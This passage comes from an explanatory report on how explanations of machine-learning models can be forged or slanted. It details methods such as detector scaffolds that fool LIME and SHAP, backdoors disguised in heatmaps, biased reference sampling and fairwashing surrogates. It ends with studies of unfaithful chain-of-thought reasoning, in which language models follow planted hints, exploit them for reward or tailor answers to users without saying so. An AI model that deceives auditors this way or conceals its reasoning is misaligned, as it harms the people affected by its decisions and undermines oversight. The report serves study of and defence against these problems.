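For 784-pixel pictures of clothes, Anders and colleagues approximated the surface around each picture with 30 dimensions. If that figure is right, the bound is 30/784, or about 0.04, on a scale where the largest conceivable error is 1. The bound is useless in the loan example, where the data have two dimensions in a space of three, so $d/D$ is 0.67, and the deception comes from the large multiplier.

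The theorem depends heavily on the manifold assumption. If real data filled the whole space, they would fix the slope in every direction, and the developer couldn't forge any of the explanation. If they lay on a surface with nearly as many dimensions as the space, the developer could control only a small part of it. Researchers generally expect the assumption to hold for images, but it remains a conjecture, and real data probably scatter around a surface instead of lying exactly on it. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it. The proof covers just three methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

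Anders and colleagues therefore tested the idea on real networks by retraining image classifiers to keep their original outputs while producing a heatmap in the shape of the number 42. On unseen test images, the forged maps scored about 0.8 on a similarity index where 1 means identical to the target. The manipulation also worked on integrated gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.24 percentage points on images of clothes and handwritten digits, and by up to 0.94 points on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. The developer needs the model's weights and training data, which a bank has for any model it trained itself. A possible remedy, based on the same geometry, is to discard the part of an explanation that points off the manifold.

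### Two models and a switch

LIME and SHAP query the model at points some distance from the original input, and a developer can exploit this without any geometry. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, combine a biased model $f$, a harmless model $\psi$, and a detector that decides which of them answers:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

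The system sends real applicants to the biased model and most of the altered copies that LIME or SHAP generates to the harmless one, so the explanation describes a model that rarely decides real applications. Slack and colleagues call this a scaffolding around the biased model.

To build the detector, they make altered copies of real records the way the explanation method would. Against LIME, they add random noise to every feature. Against SHAP, they overwrite a random subset of features with values from ten typical background records. They then train a random forest to tell the real records from the altered ones, which is easy because so many altered records look unlike real data.

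The experiments used three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal histories and risk scores. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 American communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The biased models were as blatant as possible, deciding by race alone in the first two datasets and by gender alone in the third. The harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the loan instalment as a percentage of income in German Credit.

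| Dataset | Race or gender displaced from first place, LIME | The same, SHAP | Decisions matching the biased model, LIME version | The same, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. In one COMPAS example, the attack changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and its weight for the invented feature from 0.0 to 0.42. When the harmless model used two invented features instead of one, LIME ranked those two highest for nearly every record.

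SHAP was harder to fool. With two invented features, the attack displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP values sum to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one accounts for the output.

The last column of the table shows a more serious weakness. For a quarter of the communities, the SHAP version gave a different decision from the biased model it was meant to protect. The likely cause is that the detector mistook real records for altered ones and passed them to the harmless model, which would have made the system's decisions less biased. If the two models agreed by chance about half the time, the detector must have misjudged around half of the communities.

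The attack's success therefore depends on how accurate the detector is. Slack and colleagues trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and measured each by its F1 score, which combines the share of altered records it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Against LIME, the attack needs a good detector but works very well once the score passes 0.8. Against SHAP, it starts to work at about 0.45 and improves gradually, but it hides race completely only with a very accurate detector.

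The developer has to supply the model and know which method the auditor will use. A model built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, while models built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The method's exact settings mattered much less. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of neighbourhood widths, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the number of background records changed from ten to five or fifteen. These conditions are realistic when an auditor queries a model from outside with a standard software package. They are much less realistic when the auditor can read the code, since the detector is a separate component that a credit model has no obvious need for.

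*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes a way to mislead LIME without a detector. LIME fits its simple model to the probabilities that the black box returns, but people usually test a classifier only on its final decisions. An applicant who scores 0.51 and one who scores 0.99 both get the loan, so a developer can change the probabilities on either side of the cut-off without changing any decisions. Noppel reports that he and his co-authors fooled both LIME and SHAP this way. They also did it by poisoning only the training data, so someone who supplies data but has no access to the model could carry out the attack.

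### Retraining an image network

With saliency maps, the developer can take a finished network and train it a little further. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, minimise

$$L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{fooling}}$$

The first term keeps the network accurate, the second rewards misleading heatmaps, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. They tried several versions of the second term. One moves the highlighted area to the picture's border, whatever the picture shows. Another lowers the importance of the pixels that originally mattered most, and a third shifts the map's centre of mass. The most ambitious version swaps the explanations of two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture.

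Heo and colleagues ran these attacks on three standard ImageNet networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The table gives the share of validation images on which the attack succeeded, by thresholds they set themselves. They tested the frame attack on 10,000 images and the swap on 200 composite pictures.

| Attack and explanation method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame, Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
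| Highlight the frame, LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Swap, elephant map, Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Swap, elephant map, LRP | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |

Making an explanation uninformative is evidently much easier than making it point to a chosen wrong object. The swap almost entirely failed on DenseNet121. Across all the attacks, classification accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

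Retraining might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet121 that they had trained to hide its most important pixels from Grad-CAM. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the network's score fell. When they used the original map's order, the score fell almost identically in the original and retrained networks, so both seemed to rely on the same parts of the picture. When they used the manipulated map's order, the score fell more slowly than when they removed pixels at random. Ju and colleagues' doubts about such removal tests apply here too, but a map that is worse than chance at finding important pixels is hard to defend as a description of the network.

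Heo and colleagues imagine a lazy developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and who retrains it to hide this instead of fixing it. They did this themselves with a network trained on census data. The developer needs the network, its training data and the usual training equipment. The scenario is plausible, partly because a regulator usually has no earlier version of the model for comparison.

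SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many copies of the picture with random noise added, was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 percentage points of accuracy to get a convincing false map from it, even by the lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five. A developer would struggle to pass off a model with that drop in accuracy as normal.

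### Misleading counterfactuals

Counterfactuals seem safer, because anyone can check whether one is true by running the changed record through the model. If the bank promises a loan at an income of £45,000, the model either grants it or doesn't. But it is much harder to check whether a counterfactual is the nearest change that works, as it is supposed to be. Auditors sometimes compare how large the required changes are for different groups. If women need far bigger changes than men to get a loan, the model treats them unfairly even though each counterfactual is true.

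The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed starts at the applicant's own record and gradually reduces a quantity that combines distance from that record with the model's score. It stops at the first local minimum it reaches, and there can be many when the model is a neural network. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) train a model to exploit this. A search from a man's real record ends far from it, as does a search from a woman's. But if the bank first adds a small fixed change $\delta$ to the man's record, such as half a year to his age, the search finds a much smaller set of changes that would get him approved.

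Training has two stages. The first finds a small $\delta$ that turns refusals into approvals for the favoured group, while keeping the model accurate. The second holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A(x+\delta))\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prot}}\big[d(x, A(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A(x))\big]\Big)^2$$

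$A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search finds from $x$, and $d$ is the distance an applicant would have to move. The averages are over refused applicants in the favoured and protected groups. The first term keeps the model accurate. The second makes the hidden route short, and the squared term makes the two groups look equal to an auditor who searches from the real records.

Slack and colleagues tested the method on Communities and Crime, where the favourable outcome for a community is a low-risk rating and the protected group is majority-black communities. They attacked four search methods, with a separate model for each. Of these, the sparse variant favours changes to fewer features, the prototype method steers the search towards realistic records, and DiCE produces several different counterfactuals, from which they kept the nearest. An unmanipulated model was 81.2% accurate.

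| Search method | Average distance, protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group with $\delta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 80.9% |
| Sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 81.1% |

With the method of Wachter and colleagues, the two groups look almost perfectly equal, yet the hidden route is twenty times shorter. With DiCE, however, a gap of 7 remained between the groups, which a careful auditor might question, and the attack on the sparse variant lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

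To carry out this attack, the model's owner must control the training and also run the system that issues the explanations, because someone has to add $\delta$ to the favoured applicants' records. They must also know which search the auditor will run, and the attack works only against searches that move downhill in this way. Slack and colleagues reply that secrecy about audits is often undesirable, and give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes its standard tests in detail. They leave open whether training a model against one search would also work against another.

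### Backdoors that hide themselves

A backdoor's trigger can be as simple as a small white square in the corner of a picture. Heatmaps tend to highlight the trigger because the network has learned to respond to it, and several defences rely on this. Noppel and his co-authors train the network to produce a misleading explanation along with the wrong answer.

They continue training a finished network on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures with the trigger, minimising

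$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, d\big(h(x),\, r_x\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the network's explanation of picture $x$ and $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants for it. For clean pictures, $r_x$ is the original network's explanation, so nothing looks amiss. For pictures with the trigger, the attacker has a choice. A meaningless pattern suggests that the explanation software has failed. A more subtle option is to use the explanation that the original network gave for the same picture without the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) calls this a full disguise, because the analyst sees a perfectly ordinary heatmap for the picture.

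Noppel tested the full disguise on a CIFAR-10 network that was originally 91.9% accurate. The backdoored versions were 90.9% to 91.9% accurate on clean pictures and classified at least 99.8% of pictures with the trigger as cars. Depending on the explanation method, the heatmaps looked the same or very similar with and without the trigger.

The disguise also defeated two automatic defences. SentiNet cuts out the area that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto other pictures to see whether it changes their classification. The overlap between the cut-out area and the trigger was 0.71 for an ordinary backdoor at SentiNet's usual threshold, but no more than 0.01 for the disguised one. Februus paints over the highlighted area before the network classifies the picture. This cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 6.3%, but the disguised backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of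 the time.

Noppel applied the method to a detector of malicious Android apps as well as to images. The trigger was ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. When the addresses were present, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless. The ten features it ranked as most important were almost always the ten the attacker had chosen, which are common in harmless apps. An analyst who checked the explanation would typically have seen only ordinary permissions and system calls.

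A backdoor can also work in reverse, so that the network gives false explanations by default and true ones when the trigger is present. Baniecki and Biecek describe an earlier attack of this kind by Viering and colleagues, which falsified Grad-CAM maps. A developer could use it to deceive an auditor and still debug the model.

The attacker needs control over training and, later, a way to place the trigger in the input. Both are plausible. Companies download networks that strangers have trained, and some rent models from outside providers. A sticker on a road sign or a web address in an app can serve as a trigger. Once the backdoor is in place, using it takes almost no time, whereas crafting ten separate pictures that fool both the classifier and Grad-CAM takes about 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The attack does require the victim to run the network as delivered, so *Revealing Vulnerabilities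 of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that alters some of the network's layers.

The attacker must also anticipate which explanation method will be used, since a backdoor trained to fool one method often fails against another. A network can be trained to fool three methods at once, but in the version of the attack meant to leave classifications unchanged, the network then correctly classified only about 80% of the images containing the trigger.

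Planting such a backdoor is much harder for someone who can only tamper with the training data. Noppel describes a master's thesis that tried it by slightly altering every training picture. The attack worked in some settings, but it took a lot of computation and failed if the victim trained on a different model of graphics card or with the pictures in a different order.

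## Can explanations be slanted without altering the model?

A bank can give a misleading account of its model without changing the model, because it usually chooses the explanation method, the records used for comparison and the way each feature is represented. When several explanations are valid, it also chooses which one to send. Any of these choices can have a respectable reason and still push gender or race down the list of factors.

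### When standard methods conflict

The easiest way to slant an explanation without altering the model is to run several standard methods on a decision and report the most convenient result. This works because the methods often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

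Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

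Two explanation methods can rank the same features differently and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a model's score is $3x_1 + x_2$, and an applicant has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first because its weight is 3, while the weight of $x_2$ is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero ranks $x_2$ first because it contributes 10 points to the score, while $x_1$ contributes 3.

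Even two versions of SHAP can give conflicting explanations of the same model. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a model in which one feature adds $2x_4$ to the output. If SHAP fills in missing features ignoring their correlations, the explanation for $x_4$ is a straight line, like its effect in the model. If SHAP accounts for the correlations, the explanation also includes part of another feature's curved effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed and compares models instead, finding that models that make the same predictions can have different attributions. A bank with several equally good candidate models could therefore choose the one whose explanations it prefers.

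Practitioners have no agreed way to settle these conflicts. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 12 of the 14 people who had met them in their own work either followed a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or had no way of deciding. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better, which favours plausibility over faithfulness. The sample is small, but it suggests that a bank using its preferred method does what many honest analysts do.

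*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to choose from, but methods that agree can still all be wrong.

### Choosing the reference data

SHAP's result also depends on whose records it uses for reference. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company could exploit this during an audit. The auditor knows that the model gives women lower scores than men. The company says that the model doesn't use gender directly, and that the gap comes from acceptable features that differ between the groups. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, with women as the cases to explain and men as the reference. The auditor has the model's score for everyone, but for privacy reasons the company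 supplies full records for only a small sample of each group.

The company picks the women at random and the men selectively. Suppose every woman scores 0.4 and every man 0.7, so the gap is −0.3. Gender contributes −0.4 and the other features +0.1 when the women are compared with one half of the men, but gender contributes −0.1 and the other features −0.2 when they are compared with the other half. In a fair sample, gender's contribution averages −0.25. If the company takes nine-tenths of the men in its sample from the second half, gender's contribution shrinks to −0.13, and the other features explain most of the gap. The auditor sees nothing odd in the scores, because every man in the sample still scores 0.7.

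To do this with real data, Laberge and colleagues give each reference record $z_j$ a weight $\omega_j$ and minimise

$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\, W(\omega)$$

Here $\phi_s(z_j)$ is the sensitive feature's average contribution when $z_j$ is the only reference, and $\beta$ is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the unmanipulated result. $W$ measures how far the weighted scores have moved from their true distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters. The company then draws its sample using these weights. It tries many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that hides the feature best while rarely failing the auditor's statistical tests.

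In 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the sensitive feature's contribution typically shrank by about 90% on COMPAS and a bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on census income data and Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently missed the manipulation. Drawing many honest samples and keeping the best one worked less well, because the averages of honest samples cluster around the true value. An earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek altered the reference records themselves, and the tests consistently caught it.

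The attack hides only one sensitive feature at a time, and it applies to the usual version of SHAP, which ignores correlations between features. It works only if gender's effect in the model depends on the other features. In a model that just adds up weighted features, gender would contribute the same amount whichever men were chosen for comparison. The company also benefits from knowing the auditor's tests, which compare only scores.

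A supervisor with access to the full dataset could test more than that. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that pick a sample to improve a fairness statistic rather than an explanation. The supervisor draws many random samples from the full data and measures how far each one is from the whole. A submitted sample is suspect if it is further away than 95% of the random ones. The same check would work for SHAP's reference records if it compared their features as well as their scores.

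### Re-encoding a feature

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show that a company can make a protected feature look less important through routine data preparation, such as grouping ages into ranges or merging small ethnic categories. In their audit scenario, the company controls both the model and how the data is prepared. The auditor receives the prepared data and can query the model and run SHAP on anyone's record, but running SHAP again doesn't help because the slant is already in the data.

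Hwang and colleagues give an example from ACS Income, a dataset of 46,144 people in Virginia that analysts use to predict who earns over $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. They divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. The model stayed the same, but age's SHAP value fell to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth.

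Grouping has this effect because SHAP swaps a person's age for other people's ages and records how much the output changes. If the bank puts ages 30 and 40 in one group and represents both as 40, swapping one age for the other doesn't change the output. The explanation for a 30-year-old applicant then describes how the model treats a 40-year-old.

The full attack searches for the group boundaries that push age furthest down the ranking. The SHAP values must still add up to the original decision for at least as many people as they do with equal ranges. In ACS Income, the sums matched the decision for 88.6% of people when age was split into two groups and 94.6% when it was split into seven. An auditor who compared the summed SHAP values with the actual decisions would therefore find some mismatches.

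Merging racial categories caused fewer mismatches. On a second, public health insurance dataset, putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another brought the importance of race close to zero. The totals still matched the decision for 98% of people. A company can also leave race split into several yes-or-no columns, each with its own small bar in the chart. Hwang and colleagues add these columns together to measure the effect of race as a whole.

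In other tests, grouping ages moved age by up to 20 places in the ranking, but Hwang and colleagues had retrained the model on the grouped data. These results are weaker evidence of manipulation, since a model that sees only broad age groups may really depend less on age. In their experimental setup, they keep the model fixed during the attack, although their formal description of the attack has the model trained on the re-encoded data.

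### Picking a convenient counterfactual

Many different changes would usually turn a refusal into an approval. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a bank favouring one demographic group can tell a refused applicant that a different income would have led to approval, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have done so too.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define when such a choice counts as cherry-picking. The bank's procedure consists of a set of models $\mathcal F$, a set of search methods $\mathcal A$ and a rule for ranking the results. For an applicant $x$, the procedure can produce the counterfactuals

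$$\mathcal E(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal F,\ A \in \mathcal A\}$$

An explanation from this set is cherry-picked if the bank's rule does not rank it first. This definition assumes that the bank chose a sound rule, including a way to break ties, before it saw the results.

Their example is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Five changed versions of her application would succeed. The distance in the last column is calculated with income and age scaled from 0 to 1, and a change of gender or job type counts as 1.

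| Option | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.04 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

If the bank's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should report option A, which reveals that gender matters. Reporting option C instead would be cherry-picking. But the bank could look at the list first and then announce that its rule is to choose the smallest distance, a standard criterion that selects option C. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

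They tested whether an auditor would notice, using census data and a version of DiCE that makes random changes until the decision flips. The hypothetical provider avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When it claimed to choose by distance, an auditor with the full code could rerun the search and find closer counterfactuals than the ones provided. When it claimed to choose by the number of changes, the first ten people showed no discrepancy because many counterfactuals tied, but eight of the first 100 people did show one.

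Detection gets much harder if the provider doesn't disclose its random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature, while the other couldn't change sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. The search stops at the first success, so barring some features can lead it to a simpler answer by chance. An auditor who looks for unusually poor counterfactuals would therefore miss many cherry-picked ones.

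No one can detect manipulation from the explanations alone, even in principle, if the model and explanation method could be anything, because any counterfactual could have come from some combination of the two. Knowing the type of model can help a little. For example, if a bank claims to use a linear model, but its counterfactuals show that a higher income helps women and hurts men, the claim must be false.

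### Publishing a fairer surrogate

The bank can also give the regulator a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one but treats people more equally. Such a surrogate can pass the usual check, fidelity, which measures how often it agrees with the real model. Suppose the real model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. If the surrogate reverses 100 refusals of women and 100 approvals of men, it approves half of each group and still agrees with the real model in 90% of cases.

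Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for such surrogates. Their program, LaundryML, produces rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules applied in order until one fits. It looks for lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, $\lambda$ sets how strongly it prefers short lists, and $\beta$ sets how much fairness matters compared with imitating the model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The program returns 50 lists for each setting, and the company can pick the one it likes best. Aïvodji and colleagues chose the most faithful list that was at most half as unfair as the model.

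| Dataset and groups compared | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending in Florida, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The Florida surrogate gives a different answer from the model in a quarter of cases, so a careful regulator might reject it. The census surrogate is more convincing, but a separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the census model and the least important in the surrogate.

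LaundryML can also write a rule list in response to a single person's complaint. For each of 2,634 women with a negative prediction in the census data, it found a list with no unfairness. This was an easy test, because each list only had to match the model's decision on that woman and treat men and women equally among people similar to her. A rule that rejected everyone similar to her would meet both conditions.

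Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the exercise on four datasets with more kinds of model. Surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model had a fidelity above 92% on census incomes, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit-card defaults. The credit-card result means little because those models were barely unfair. COMPAS, where fidelity was lowest, was a harder test because its models were much more unfair.

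The surrogates worked almost as well on people whose data wasn't used to build them, so a regulator can't reliably expose one by testing it on new cases. They often worked for other models too. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of census records agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%, so a bank could update its model and keep using the old explanation.

### Telling a defensible choice from manipulation

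The same choice about what to leave out of an explanation can be reasonable for one purpose and deceptive for another. A bank that leaves gender out of its counterfactuals helps someone who wants to know how to get a loan, because advice to change gender is no use to them. But if someone asks whether the bank discriminates, leaving gender out hides the answer. The bank should therefore have to justify its choice by the question it is answering, and use a different explanation when the question changes.

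It also matters whether the conclusion depends on the choice. If gender ranks near the top with every reasonable reference sample and age grouping, the bank's choice makes little difference. If gender falls far down the ranking with only one of them, the bank needs a good reason for using that one. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest a similar test for surrogates, which is to calculate the unfairness of the fairest and least fair surrogates at a given level of fidelity. If the range is wide, the published surrogate reveals little about the model's fairness. The range was wider for the census income data than for COMPAS.

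Disclosure makes these comparisons possible. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the baseline and the treatment of missing features. With that information, others can repeat the calculation and vary the assumptions. But Hinns and colleagues stress that repeating it can't reveal how many other results the bank discarded. In the attack by Laberge and colleagues, an auditor who reruns SHAP on the company's sample gets the same misleading answer and may trust it more.

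Fixing the choices in advance is a stronger safeguard, provided the bank can't experiment first. Hinns and colleagues recommend seeds set by policy, limits on computation stated in steps rather than seconds, and standards shared across an industry. A bank that tried 50 seeds in private and then "pre-registered" the best one would technically comply with such a rule, so someone else should choose the seeds. Someone else should also choose the reference data. In Laberge and colleagues' audit, the auditor already has a list of everyone's scores, so it could pick entries at random and ask for those records.

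The drawback of a fixed procedure is that a dishonest developer knows exactly which explanation to train a model to fool. Keeping the random draws secret until the bank has handed over its model would help only partly, since Slack and colleagues' attack on SHAP didn't depend on knowing the auditor's exact settings.

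## Can the explanations language models write be trusted?

A bank could also let a language model write the explanation. Instead of a bar chart, the applicant would get a paragraph explaining that their income was too low for the loan. If the language model made the decision, it may have written out its reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought, or it may have decided first and given a reason only when asked. In other cases, a separate credit model makes the decision and the language model only describes it. A chain of thought comes before the decision, so it isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, but people often read it as one.

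### Why the text can differ from the computation

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each by running all the text so far through its network. The reasoning it writes before an answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence that answer. But the network also receives the original question and can compute an answer directly from it, regardless of the written reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers gives the same reward whether or not the written reasoning describes how the network reached them.

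An explanation that a language model writes after answering can't have influenced the answer. The model writes text that fits the question and the answer, but nothing forces that text to match the computation that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these self-explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. It also points out that a model can answer the same question differently on two runs and explain itself differently each time, so one run is weak evidence of whether its explanations can be trusted.

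A language model that describes another system has only the information in its prompt. If the bank gives it a SHAP chart that hides the effect of gender, its letter to the applicant will probably leave out gender too.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. If it rarely does, the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues ran this kind of test on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answers depended on it much more in some tasks than in others.

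Sometimes reading a model's written reasoning is enough to see that it doesn't explain the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to counting problems. In 434 of them, a reader could not have derived the final number from the written reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained no arithmetic, some contradicted the answer, and some labeled as correct a number that had appeared before any counting began.

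### Planting a hint

Most reasoning is harder to check, because nobody can see the calculation it is supposed to describe. Researchers instead plant a cue that they expect to affect the answer and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where some prompts included an answer suggested by an authority figure. According to Young, such cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

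In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

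Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints made of added text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. Under a looser method, any reasoning that contained telltale phrases, such as one about what the professor believes, was accepted, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining cases.

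| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgement | Acknowledged, by the looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

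With the professor hint, a model could mention the professor, say it will work out the answer independently, and then argue for the professor's choice. The looser method would count that as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge might not.

With Sonnet as the judge, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its result in Anthropic's study, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the increase is not good evidence that the model had become more likely to disclose hints.

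A reader who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, so there was little reason for the answer to discuss the hint.

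### When the cue arrives in a document

In practice, a model is more likely to pick up a cue from a document than from a hint attached to a question. For example, a bank's assistant might find an old email in which a manager says what kind of customer he prefers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of situation with questions on contested matters, such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A cue in the user's message or in material returned by a tool reveals which side the user favours. The cue may state the preference outright, or the model may have to infer it from emails or browsing history.

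They counted the reasoning as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference, and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then the rate of silent tailoring is

$$F(1-V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning admits it in 60% of those, 20% of all answers are silently tailored.

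All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between tool and message cues by at most 7 points.

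The absolute rates are less certain. Between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on the condition. With only two sides to choose from, some answers would have matched by chance, and in those cases the cue had no influence to admit. The comparison between messages and tools is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

### Does an explanation help predict the next decision?

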